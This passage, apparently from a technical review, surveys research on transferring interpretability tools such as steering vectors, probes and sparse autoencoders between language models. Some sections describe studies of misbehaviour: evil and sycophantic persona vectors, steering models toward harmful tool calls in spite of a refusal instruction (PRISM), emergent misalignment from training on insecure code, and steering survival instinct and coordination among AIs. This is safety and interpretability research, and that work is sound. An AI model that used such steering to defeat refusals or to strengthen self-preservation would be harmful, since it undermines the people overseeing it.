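The shared part of the dictionary can also carry a steering vector from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with persona vectors, directions that give a model a character trait. To move a vector v from Llama to Qwen3, they found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to v, and averaged the same features' Qwen3 directions:

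v′ = Σ w_i d_i^Qwen / Σ w_i

The weight w_i is the cosine similarity between v and feature i's Llama direction. They then rescaled v′ to the length of v.

The three transferred vectors were for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. The highest cosine similarity between any of them and a single dictionary feature was 0.38, so the vectors were not just copies of directions in the dictionary. Even so, Qwen3 flattered the user when the sycophantic vector was applied and invented Nobel Prize winners when the hallucinating one was applied.

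The evidence is a set of sample answers, without scores or a comparison with Qwen3's own persona vectors. The features behind each vector suggest that some transfers were cleaner than others. Those behind the evil vector included sadism, manipulation and fraud. The top features for the hallucinating vector were formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists, which describe a style a model might use when making things up, rather than fabrication itself.

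A crosscoder has two drawbacks as a common space for tools. It computes the feature activations f from all the models' activations, so properly analysing how one model processes a text requires running the others on that text too. It also covers only the models it was trained on.

### The Universal Activation Bus

Kim and colleagues designed their Universal Activation Bus to avoid both problems. The shared space is an ordinary 3,072-dimensional vector space with no sparse features. Four models define it: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. Each contributes activations from halfway through its layers.

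Before any mapping, the bus normalises each model's activations by subtracting the average, dividing each entry by its standard deviation, and whitening the result. Whitening removes the correlations between entries so that the activations vary about equally in every direction. This matters because uneven variance across directions caused much of the trouble with Gemma in Sadeghi and Becker's transfers. If two models' activations differ only by an invertible linear transformation, exact whitening reduces the difference to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Kim and colleagues use a slightly weakened version because exact whitening would magnify directions that are mostly noise.

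An activation h of model m then enters and leaves the common space as follows:

z = Φ_in(N_m(h) A_m)

ĥ = N_m⁻¹(Φ_out(z) B_m)

For model m, N_m is the normalisation, and the matrices A_m and B_m are its two adapters. All the models share Φ_in and Φ_out, which are small non-linear networks. To translate from Llama to Qwen3, one computes z with Llama's N and A, then computes ĥ from z with Qwen3's B and N⁻¹.

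Training combines three losses:

L = L_self + L_cross + 0.1 L_contrast

The first loss compares an activation with its reconstruction after it is mapped into the common space and back. The second translates one model's activation into another model's space and compares it with that model's real activation for the same text. Neither requires two models to place the same text at the same point in the common space, so the third loss adds that requirement. For a batch of 4,096 texts, it computes the cosine similarity between one model's vector for a text and the other model's vectors for all the texts. It divides the similarities by 0.07 and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. The loss is small when the matching text has nearly all the probability. If the matching text had a similarity of 0.9 and its only competitor had 0.7, the match would get a probability of about 0.95.

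To add a model later, Kim and colleagues train only the new model's adapters and freeze everything else. They train the adapters to match the new model's vector for each text to the average of the four original models' vectors, and to reconstruct the new model's activation after mapping it into the shared space and back. This training needs no labels, and nothing already in the space changes, so existing tools keep working on existing models. For a model of width 3,072, the two adapters have 18.9 million weights.

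On new text from the training corpus, R@1 is 99.6% or higher for every pair of models. The contrastive loss trains almost exactly what R@1 measures, so these scores are less impressive than they look. On 3,600 texts from other datasets, R@1 falls to between 61% and 79%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the many similar texts in that collection, and the right text is among the ten nearest at least 80% of the time. A better reason for caution is that a model can have a high R@1 even when its activations are reconstructed poorly. When OLMo-2-7B was added with only 3,000 matched positions, its R@1 was about 89%, but its round-trip FVE was −0.55, which is worse than guessing the average activation.

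### One probe, one dictionary and one interpreter

Kim and colleagues trained one linear probe for each of nine properties, using pooled vectors from the four original models. They then applied the probes unchanged to OLMo, which they had added later. The table gives each probe's AUC and shows whether its positive and negative examples came from the same dataset.

| Property | Four original models | OLMo | Same dataset |
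|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.943–0.964 | 0.970 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 1.000 | 1.000 | No |
| Science | 0.987–0.999 | 0.995 | No |
| Factual questions | 0.991–1.000 | 0.981 | No |
| Sycophancy | 1.000 | 1.000 | Different parts of one |
| Toxicity | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | No |
| Sentiment | 0.856–0.959 | 0.968 | Yes |
| Emotion | 0.807–0.888 | 0.863 | Yes |
| Social bias | 0.956–0.988 | 0.853 | Yes |

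Pooling the models does not reduce the probes' performance. Their macro-averaged AUROC on the original models is 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes trained separately on each model's own activations. The pooled probes also transfer to OLMo, a model they were never trained on, where they reach 0.959.

Several of these tasks are too easy to show much, though. The toxicity probe separates toxic comments from news articles, so it could succeed by recognising news. On the four properties whose examples come from a single dataset, the OLMo average is 0.91. The clearest loss is on social bias, where OLMo scores about 0.1 below the worst of the original models. Kim and colleagues don't give scores for probes trained on OLMo itself, so some of that gap may be due to OLMo rather than the transfer.

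Kim and colleagues also trained one SAE on the common space, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time. For the same text, two models typically activate about 24 of the same 32 features, and pairs that include OLMo overlap as much as the rest. But the shared SAE is noticeably less accurate than SAEs trained on each model alone. Replacing a model's activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction adds 0.19 to 0.40 to the next-token loss, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for the model's own SAE. Kim and colleagues describe this as keeping 94% to 99% of the separate SAE's usefulness, on a scale where replacing the activation with all zeros scores 0%. Since that replacement adds 4.5 to 8.7 to the loss, almost any sensible reconstruction would score well.

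The third tool was a natural-language autoencoder built for Qwen2.5-7B, which describes an activation in words and rebuilds it from the description. Vitenko tried to move the same kind of tool between Qwen3 models. Kim and colleagues added Qwen2.5-7B to the bus and translated other models' activations into its space. They then trained a text classifier to identify, from a description, which of the nine properties' datasets the input came from. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5's own activations, 88% to 94% for the four original models, and 84.9% for OLMo. Nearly all of OLMo's deficit was in sentiment, where the classifier recognised only 6% of cases. The sentiment probe had worked well on OLMo in the common space, so the information was lost either in the translation into Qwen2.5's space or in the description. Sorting descriptions into nine broad categories is also a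 lenient test, since a description can get the topic right and the details wrong.

### When a model is wider than the common space

OLMo's activations have 4,096 entries, more than the common space can hold. When Kim and colleagues trained all five models together, the round-trip fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.769 for OLMo and at least 0.989 for the others. When they added OLMo later, its FVE was 0.734.

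This loss is about as large as we would expect from the widths. A perfectly whitened activation varies equally in every direction, so passing it through 3,072 entries can preserve at most 3,072/4,096 = 0.75 of the variance. The 0.769 is slightly higher, presumably because the whitening is only approximate. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have the same width as OLMo, reach 0.735 and 0.731. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has a width of 3,584, the limit is 0.86 and the result is 0.833.

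Whitening also exaggerates how much is lost, because it gives directions that hardly vary the same weight as directions that vary a lot. Replacing OLMo's activation with its round-trip version raises the next-token loss by only 0.043. A wider common space would presumably recover most of the variance, but every model would need a larger adapter.

### The models that failed the screening

All these results come from models that had already passed a test. Kim and colleagues used ridge regression on 40,000 matched positions to fit linear maps between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B, and kept the candidate if R@1 exceeded 50% among 4,096 new positions.

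| Candidate | R@1 (%) | FVE, from Llama | FVE, to Llama | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6 | 0.408 | 0.356 | Kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3 | 0.373 | 0.373 | Kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9 | 0.345 | 0.444 | Kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6 | 0.400 | 0.380 | Kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7 | −0.060 | −0.102 | Rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6 | 0.044 | −0.052 | Rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7 | 0.180 | −0.030 | Rejected |
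| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0 | 0.100 | −0.040 | Rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1 | 0.300 | −1.334 | Rejected |

Five of the nine candidates failed, and no score fell between 5% and 98%. Using Qwen3 as the reference instead of Llama gave the same split. Kim and colleagues later added ten more checkpoints successfully, but all ten came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, which were already in the space.

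They don't explain why the five models failed. Other results make it doubtful that the cause is these models organising information differently from Llama. Wolfram and Schein found clearly matching layers in Mistral-7B and a larger Llama model. Sadeghi and Becker's affine maps, including some to and from Gemma-3-12B, explained about half or more of the variance on neutral text. Ognev and colleagues also fitted ridge maps between four models, including Gemma 3 1B. These maps explained an average of 61% of the variance over the twelve directions, half of which involve Gemma.

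The all-or-nothing result looks more like a technical fault, because if compatibility were a matter of degree, some candidates should also have had intermediate scores. A few enormous activations could cause it, since a linear map turns an extreme input into an extreme prediction. That would fit the FVE of −1.334 for Apertus. Mismatched token positions could also cause it. Kim and colleagues checked how often token boundaries agreed for the models they kept, but report no such check for the ones they rejected. Fitting the same maps on final tokens only, which need no alignment, would help distinguish these explanations.

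Until someone does this, a pass or fail on the screening test is useful in practice but provides little evidence of how common shared representations are. The test takes little compute and needs no labels, so anyone planning to connect a new model can run it first.

### SharedSAE

SharedSAE, by Ognev and colleagues, also uses a shared dictionary but is designed to run on one model at a time. They trained it on activations from about 85% of the way through Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same 32,768 numbered features, with 128 active at each position.

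The method chooses the active features by combining feature strengths from all the models. Gemma's activations are far larger than the others', so if the strengths were just added up, the choice would depend almost entirely on Gemma. In a test of that version, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total and Qwen3 for the other 7%. Ognev and colleagues therefore divide each model's vector of strengths by its norm before adding, which they call a normalised vote. The following example has two models and three features, only one of which can be active.

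| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, strengths | 3 | 4 | 0 | |
| Model B, strengths | 0 | 300 | 400 | |
| Sum of strengths | 3 | 304 | 400 | Feature 3 |
| Model A, divided by 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | |
| Model B, divided by 500 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| Sum after division | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | Feature 2 |

The normalised vote selects feature 2, which both models use. The division affects only which feature is selected, and each decoder still uses its own model's original strengths.

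Two further parts of the training make the dictionary usable. The first is cross-reconstruction, which requires one model's feature strengths, after rescaling, to reconstruct the other models' activations. Without it, each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changes, but the FVE for reconstructing one model's activations from another's strengths drops from 0.60 to 0.04. So four models can use the same feature numbers and reconstruct their own activations well, even when their strengths are of little use for reconstructing each other's.

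The second is model dropout. At half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features alone, as it must in use. In an early test, Gemma's FVE when selecting alone was 0.16 without dropout and 0.73 with it.

### How much the four models share

The table gives the FVE of SharedSAE when each model chooses its own features, next to an SAE trained only on that model.

| Model | Dedicated SAE | SharedSAE | Share kept |
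|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.807 | 0.794 | 98% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.812 | 0.795 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.868 | 0.821 | 95% |
| Mean | 0.831 | 0.803 | 96.6% |

An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same data averaged 0.574. SharedSAE's reconstructions also preserve the models' predictions nearly as well as dedicated SAEs' reconstructions do. On a scale where replacing the activation with its average scores 0 and leaving it unchanged scores 1, SharedSAE scores 0.957 and the dedicated SAEs score 0.963.

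When the four models select features separately for the same text, they agree on an average of 59 of the 128 features. A feature's strength in one model has a median correlation of 0.79 with its strength in another. For comparison, Ognev and colleagues trained SAEs separately and matched their features afterward, which gave 0.43 between different models and 0.77 between two SAEs of the same model trained from different seeds. Part of SharedSAE's advantage comes from its training objective, which favors selecting the same features with matching strengths across models. On Wikipedia articles, which were not in the training data, the median correlation is still 0.72.

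Training never optimised what the features mean to people, so labels are a more independent test. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features and scored how clearly each description fitted the feature in each model. Only 17% of the descriptions scored at least 0.9 out of 1 in at least one model. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models, although that average includes the model in which they reached 0.9. Dedicated SAEs also produced few clear labels under the same procedure, so the low percentage is not specific to shared dictionaries. In a second test, the researchers labelled 90 features separately for each model, using that model's own top examples, and compared the labels only afterwards. For 88 features, all four labels described the same concept. But the researchers had chosen these features partly for their high correlations between models, so the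 result is not representative of the whole dictionary.

A label that fits a feature in two models describes when the feature is active, not how it affects the output. Ognev and colleagues calculated two scores for each labelled feature, one for how it relates to the input and one for its effect on the output. Across pairs of models, the scores correlated at 0.52 and 0.48. Even a high correlation between effect scores would only mean that features with a strong effect in one model tend to have a strong effect in another, not that the effects are the same.

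Each feature's effects were tested by adding its direction to each model and listing the 30 tokens this made more likely. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. This somewhat understates the agreement, because words with the same meaning in different languages count as no overlap. For example, a feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen3.

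Steering gave clearer results. Twelve labelled features, added at their strongest natural activations, raised the share of texts that contained the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points in each model, while random features of the same size changed it by at most 4. Doubling the strength raised the share by 30 to 42 points but made the text less coherent. Features for broad topics such as geology or religion steered most of the models, but features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, steered none. A shared label is therefore safer to rely on for monitoring than for steering.

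### Adding a hybrid model

Ognev and colleagues add a new model to SharedSAE by training an encoder and decoder for it while keeping the original models' parts fixed. When they left out each of the four original models in turn and added it afterwards, it reached 97% to 98% of the performance of a dedicated SAE. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat version of one of the original models, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer, slightly exceeded the performance of their dedicated SAEs.

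The hybrid Qwen3.5-2B was the only model with a different architecture. Two training runs differed in whether the new model ever chose its own features:

| Training | FVE, Qwen3.5 choosing alone | Share of a dedicated SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original models always choose | 0.349 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5 chooses half the time | 0.779 | 97% |

Qwen3.5's hybrid architecture doesn't explain the poor result in the first row. When features were selected using the original four models' activations, both runs reconstructed Qwen3.5's activations about equally well, so the shared features suited the hybrid in both runs. But the first run never learned to select the right features from Qwen3.5's activations alone. Gemma, an ordinary transformer, had failed in the same way without dropout.

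The 97% is weaker evidence of a common representation than it seems. The "frozen dictionary" fixes the features' numbering and labels, but the new model's directions are still trained. At a width of 2,048, the new encoder and decoder contain about 134 million weights, as many as a dedicated SAE and over ten times as many as a pair of bus adapters. A network of that size should reconstruct well almost regardless of how the features are numbered. Qwen3.5's feature strengths have a median correlation of 0.78 with those of the four transformers, the same as among the transformers themselves, which is better evidence of a common representation.

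It takes less compute to map Qwen3.5's activations linearly into Qwen3's space, which then serves as the common space, and use Qwen3's encoder and decoder there. This reached only 67% of a dedicated SAE's performance, though the correlations stayed high at 0.76. A linear map apparently preserves much of what the features respond to but loses detail needed for reconstruction. It might be enough for someone who only wants to read labelled features. The full procedure mainly saves the work of relabelling the features, since it takes about as much training as a new SAE.

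SharedSAE has so far covered only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and English text.

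## Whether a translated activation works inside another model

Researchers test mapped activations in three ways, listed here from least to most strict:

| Test | What researchers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Compare a mapped activation with the target's own activation for the same text | Cosine similarity, variance explained, R@1 |
| Steering | Add a mapped direction to the target's activations | Change in the target's behaviour |
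| Replacement | Put a mapped activation in place of the target's own and run the remaining layers | Next-token loss or correct answers |

The order is approximate because a mapped vector can steer the target model well without resembling that model's own vector. Sadeghi and Becker found this for sentiment in Gemma.

Similarity between activations is weak evidence on its own that a translated activation will work in another model. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 models on 800 reasoning problems and found that their activations were most alike on the problems where their reasoning failed. The information their activations had in common also had little causal effect on the models' answers.

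### Replacing activations in Pythia

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to pass a reasoning state from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The models share an architecture and a tokenizer, so their tokens line up exactly, but they differ in width and depth. Both models processed the same prompt, a passage followed by a question that requires combining several facts. Zhang and Xin used a linear map to convert the smaller model's activations, taken at two-thirds of its depth, to the larger model's width. They inserted the converted activations at the same relative depth in the larger model, which then generated an answer.

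Zhang and Xin trained the map on activations rescaled to length 1. Its outputs closely resembled the target activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and an R² (the fraction of variance explained) of 0.88. They then ran 396 questions and counted an answer as correct if the right word or phrase appeared anywhere in it.

| What happened to Pythia-410M's activations | Share correct |
|---|---|
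| No change | 0.088 |
| No change, but text from Pythia-160M replaced the passage | 0.083 |
| Mapped activations added at low strength | 0.093 |
| Mapped activations partly replaced them | 0.049 |
| Mapped activations fully replaced them | 0.003 |
| Same, after rescaling to the usual length | 0.008 |
| Mapped activations from a different prompt replaced them | 0.006 |
| Random vectors of the usual length replaced them | 0.000 |
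| Zeros replaced them | 0.003 |
| Removed and put back unchanged | 0.088 |

Full replacement reduced the number of correct answers from 35 to about 1. Adding the mapped activations raised the score by 0.4 percentage points, which is not a clear gain (95% interval −0.4 to +1.3). However, the added vectors were multiplied by 0.01, so even at the usual length they would have changed the activations by only about 1%.

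The mapped vectors were far too short, but this was not the main problem. Their average length was 0.85, compared with 68.7 for Pythia-410M's own activations. Pythia normalises activations before each layer, so a vector's length has little effect on the input to the first layer after the insertion. But that layer then adds an output of its usual size to the residual stream, so a short vector makes up little of the sum. Rescaling the mapped vectors corrected their length but recovered only about two more answers.

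In the controls, putting the model's own activations back left the score unchanged, which rules out a bug in the insertion code. Mapped activations from the right prompt did about as well as those from a different prompt. Both scores were so close to zero that the map could be losing everything or only slightly too much.

The baseline is weak, because Pythia-410M answers fewer than 9% of the questions correctly without any intervention. The smaller model received the same prompt, so it probably had little information that the larger one lacked, and its written text didn't help either. The lack of gain from adding its activations is therefore unsurprising. The collapse under replacement is more informative, but it comes from one pair of models, one layer, one kind of task and one linear map. Chen and colleagues' stitched Pythia models lost accuracy without collapsing, so the result may be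 partly specific to this map.

### What a high cosine can hide

Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a large component that all activations have in common can hide disagreement in the rest. As an illustration, suppose every activation at some layer contains the same component of length 10, and the information about a particular text is in a second component of length 2, at right angles to the first. A mapped activation has the common component right, but its second component is unrelated to the target's. The cosine similarity is

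(10 × 10) / (√(10² + 2²) × √(10² + 2²)) = 100 / 104 ≈ 0.96

although the informative parts do not agree at all. An activation from a completely different text would score about the same, so a reported cosine is hard to interpret without the figure for mismatched texts.

These numbers are invented, and this effect alone can't explain the Pythia failure. R² compares the error with how much activations vary around their average, so reproducing a component that never varies doesn't raise it. In the illustration, the squared error is 2² + 2² = 8 and the variance is 2² = 4, which gives an R² of 1 − 8/4 = −1. Zhang and Xin's map has an R² of 0.88, so it captures most of the variation between activations.

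They attribute it to remaining errors in the direction or distribution of the mapped vectors, but don't identify those errors. The largest variations may not be the most important. If 88% of the variance came from things like word position and punctuation, a map could capture all of it and still lose the facts needed for the answer. Errors may also build up, because the replacement covers the whole prompt and later layers attend to activations that are all slightly wrong.

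A third possibility is that the map fits the test questions less well than the 0.88 suggests, since fit can depend heavily on the choice of text. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between 11 models on prompts from one subject area at a time. The average R² was 0.48 on new prompts from the same area and −1.94 on prompts from eight other areas.

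### Passing one model's state to another

Kim and colleagues' Universal Activation Bus did much better in a milder version of the replacement test. Model A processes the beginning of a text up to its middle layer. The bus translates A's activation at the last token into model B's space, where it replaces B's own activation at that position. B's upper layers then predict the next token, with no extra training. Kim and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 texts for each of the 20 ordered pairs of five models.

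The combined model chose the same next token as B alone in 72% to 88% of cases, compared with 59% to 67% agreement between A and B on their own. When B was one of the four models that define the common space, the replacement changed the next-token loss by −0.02 to +0.07.

When B was OLMo, which joined the common space later, the loss rose by 0.27 to 0.38. The training procedure offers a better explanation for this than OLMo's greater width, which Kim and colleagues connect to the rise. OLMo's adapters were trained to rebuild its activations from OLMo's own vectors in the common space, but not from other models' vectors. Width is unlikely to be the main cause, because sending OLMo's own activation into the common space and back barely raises its loss.

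Agreement with model A barely changed. For example, Qwen3 alone agreed with Llama on 67.2% of next tokens, and the model that combined Llama's lower half with Qwen3's upper half agreed with Llama on 67.8%. The translation therefore seems to carry the content of the text but little that is distinctive about A. When asked to complete a sentence about which AI model it was, the combined model named Qwen. This is expected, because training teaches the bus to predict the activation that B would have had for the same text.

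The main limitation is that only the last position changes. B keeps its own activations for every earlier token, and its upper layers can recover much of the text from them through attention. The last activation does matter, since replacing activations with zeros sharply raised the loss in Kim and colleagues' SAE tests. But zeros are unlike anything the model normally processes, so an activation from an unrelated text would be a fairer comparison. The five models had also passed a compatibility screening that five other candidates failed.

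### Why adding is more forgiving than replacing

Steering adds a direction to the original activation, which later layers can still use, and the direction only has to be roughly right. If it is 60 degrees off, half its length still lies along the intended direction, and the researcher can double the strength to compensate. A translated activation that replaces the original has to contain everything later layers use, and there is no strength to adjust.

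Small angular errors also matter more when the whole activation is replaced. At a length of 68.7 and a cosine of 0.97, the error in a rescaled Pythia activation has a length of about 16. A steering vector one-tenth as long as the activation would have a length of about 7. A replacement that looks almost perfect can therefore disturb the activation more than twice as much as steering does, and it also removes information.

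The two tests are still related. Armstrong and colleagues replaced a target model's activations on ordinary prompts with activations mapped from different source models, then measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. For a given target, sources that changed the predictions less tended to provide better steering directions, with a correlation of −0.46 between disruption and steering quality. Choosing the least disruptive source for each target raised the average steering effect from 54% to 67% of the effect of the target's own direction.

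### Steering larger models with PRISM

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested steering transfer on harmful tool calls, in which a model asks outside software to do something wrong, such as rejecting job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They computed a direction in a smaller model by comparing its activations on requests that led to more harmful calls with those on requests that led to fewer. They then mapped the direction to a larger model of the same family.

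Bonás and colleagues built the map from 1,024 harmless tool-use prompts that both models processed. They reduced each model's activations to their 256 main directions of variation and fitted a ridge regression between the two sets. They tested the result on 800 responses per condition, from 40 scenarios in five languages. The system prompt included an instruction to refuse unethical requests when they added the direction, but not when they subtracted it. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of responses with a harmful call, for the mapped direction and for one computed in the larger model itself.

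| Models | Adding, mapped | Adding, own | Subtracting, mapped | Subtracting, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | – | – |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 | −29.9 |

Qwen made too few harmful calls to test whether subtracting the mapped directions would reduce them. The directions changed accuracy on legitimate tool-use tasks by at most 2.2 points, so they did not simply break the models.

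The table isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of direction, because Bonás and colleagues chose a strength for each one separately. At equal strength, the larger model's own direction had the bigger effect in three of the four comparisons for Ministral and Llama. The quality of the map again predicted its effect poorly. For Qwen, the 256 directions captured only 24% of the steering vector's squared length, compared with 59% for Ministral, yet the Qwen vector had by far the largest effect.

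Random directions of the same length changed the rate of harmful calls by at most 1.6 points. As a harder control, Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels that recorded which requests had led to harmful calls and recomputed the direction in Llama 70B. This should have made the direction meaningless, but adding it raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the mapped direction at the same strength. A direction for calling any tool raised them by 41.4 points, so part of the effect in Llama may be a general increase in tool use. The shuffled direction had no such effect in the other two models, and subtracting it in Llama was only half as effective as subtracting the mapped one.

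Language models judged all the responses, and the estimated size of the effects also depends on which model judged them. For Llama 70B, two judges disagreed on 59% of the responses that might have contained a harmful call, and the estimated reduction from subtracting the direction ranged from 12 to 39 points.

### Whether the map produces the effect by itself

A mapped direction can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the source model. The simplest is that any change of the same size to the activations would have had the same effect. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models from different families on insecure code. The models then often put code into answers to unrelated questions. In six of the 12 ordered pairs, subtracting a misalignment direction mapped from another model reduced the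 number of these answers by 13 to 46 out of 115. But random directions, or directions at right angles to the mapped one, had comparable effects, and all six pairs failed Syed's test for a specific effect.

When no transfer was involved, random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models, so the problem arose in the transfer. The maps may have been poor, because Syed fitted them on activations from only 115 prompts, far fewer than the number of dimensions in those activations. The choice of behaviour may also matter, since almost any disturbance might stop a model from inserting code, whereas making it refuse a harmless request takes a more specific change.

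The main objection to steering transfer is that the steering direction may come entirely from the map rather than from the source model. A linear map fitted to a target model builds its outputs from that model's own activations. If the training text contains a strong contrast, such as harmful and harmless requests, the map may turn almost any input into the target's direction for that contrast.

Suppose the first coordinate stands for refusal in both models, and the fitted map turns (1, 0) into (10, 0) and (0, 1) into (3, 1). The source direction (0, 1) is unrelated to refusal, but its mapped version has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the target's refusal direction. Adding the mapped vector would make the target refuse, and a researcher who had tested only this direction could wrongly conclude that it represents refusal in both models. Keeping the map's constant term makes the problem worse.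 Jiralerspong and Bricken kept it, as do Bello and colleagues in their formula for steering vectors, but Bonás and colleagues drop it.

PRISM and the steering tests of SharedSAE's features add random directions to the target as a control, but this does not address this objection because those directions never pass through the map. Jiralerspong and Bricken used no random control for their persona vectors. Three other controls are more useful.

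### Random source directions

The most direct check is to send random source directions through the same map, as Vitenko did within the Qwen3 family. Armstrong and colleagues ran this check for a refusal direction across models from five families, with 1B to 72B parameters. They measured how often each direction made the target model refuse harmless requests, as a share of the effect of the target's own refusal direction.

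| Direction | Text used to fit the map | Share of the target's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Refusal | The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |
| Refusal | School mathematics problems only | 2% |
| Random | 5,400 ordinary questions | 0% |

The last row is good evidence against the objection for the map fitted on ordinary questions. But Armstrong and colleagues did not send random directions through the map that produced the 102%. The objection is strongest for that map, because its training text included the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. They also found that the target's refusal direction could be built from the same 32 requests without a source model, and that it had 97% of the usual effect. The 54% is therefore better evidence than the 102% that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways, although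 the 102% matters more to someone who only wants the transfer to work.

The gap between the two figures follows from how ridge regression works. It can't learn where to send a direction along which the training texts never vary, so it sends that direction to zero. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score:

c = ‖δ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX‖ / ‖δ‖

Here δ is the source direction, the rows of X are the source activations used to fit the map, minus their average, and λ is the regression's penalty on large weights. When the activations' variation along δ is unrelated to their variation in other directions, the score is s/(s + λ), where s is the total squared variation along δ. If s is nine times λ, the score is 0.9. Ordinary questions gave an average score of 0.88 for refusal, and adding the extra requests raised it to 0.995. Runs that scored at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect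 on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

Text that covers the behaviour makes the transfer work, but it may also let the map learn the target's direction by itself. A stricter control than random directions would help, because random directions lie mostly where activations hardly vary and so may be too easy to beat. Experimenters could instead send through a direction for some other real concept, or one computed from shuffled labels. The Llama result in PRISM suggests that this could change the conclusion.

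### Rotations and held-out data

Another control is to restrict the map to a rotation. Directions that are unrelated in the source model then remain unrelated in the target, which rules out a map like the one that produced (3, 1). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* fits a rotation on the steering vectors for one set of words and tests it on words with different stems. It also fits a second rotation to shuffled word pairs. This second rotation should fail if the correct pairing matters.

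A map with less freedom can do better on some measures. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) mapped activations between models that had each learned a single language. Rotations had a larger average error than affine maps (0.69 compared with 0.44) but retrieved the matching text more accurately (88.7% correct). A failed rotation is harder to interpret, because it may be caused only by stretched directions like Gemma's.

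The remaining control is to fit the map on text unrelated to the behaviour. PRISM does this with harmless prompts, and Sadeghi and Becker do it with Wikipedia sentences. Besides truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker mapped a direction that makes models say they don't know an answer. They tested it on factual questions that the target model had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The mapped directions increased "don't know" answers by 30% to 79% as much as the target's own direction did. Probes for the same property kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance.

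## Steering recurrent and state-space models

In the experiments so far, researchers computed a steering vector on one model and moved it to another. In method transfer, they compute the vector on the target model itself, so they don't need a map between the two models' activations. Researchers can apply the transformer method unchanged to the residual streams of Mamba and RWKV, and they can also intervene on these models' recurrent state.

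### Contrastive activation addition

Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use the difference of averages described in the first section, computed over pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour z and one not. For layer l, the vector is

r_l = E[h_l | z] − E[h_l | not z]

While the model generates text, they add a multiple of this vector to the activation:

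h_l′ = h_l + α r_l

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. Rimsky and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and add the vector at every token after the prompt.

Each pair in their dataset is two copies of one question, each ending with the letter of a different answer. For example, one question is whether the model consents to being changed to use more slang, and the answers are "Yes, I consent" and "No". The averages come from the activations at the answer letter.

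### Mamba and RWKV compared with transformers

Paulo and colleagues applied this recipe to two recurrent models and two transformers. They first posted the study in 2024, and the AAAI conference published it in 2025 as *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

| Recurrent model | Transformer | Same pretraining data | Same chat fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2.8b | BTLM 3b | Yes (SlimPajama) | Yes (OpenHermes 2.5) |
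| RWKV-v5 7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | No | No |

The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preference for immediate rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Paulo and colleagues measured how much steering changed the probability of the answer showing each behaviour, with multipliers mostly between −3 and 3. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers of all four models.

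The largest change was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many of the behaviours, and steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. In the larger pair, RWKV also responded less than Llama on those two behaviours, but its responses were steadier. Llama's sometimes reversed as the multiplier increased.

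These results do not show that recurrent models are harder to steer. Only Mamba and BTLM share their training data. RWKV and Llama differ in both pretraining and chat training, and either difference could affect how easily steering changes a model's answers. Even between Mamba and BTLM, the difference between 0.15 and 0.2 is small, and the two figures are for different behaviours.

The vectors also had different lengths, so the same multiplier could steer one model weakly and another strongly. Paulo and colleagues chose not to normalise them because the models' activations differ in size, and vectors of equal length would not have had equal effects either. Sadeghi and Becker used a fairer method, setting each vector's strength so that all vectors disturb unrelated text equally.

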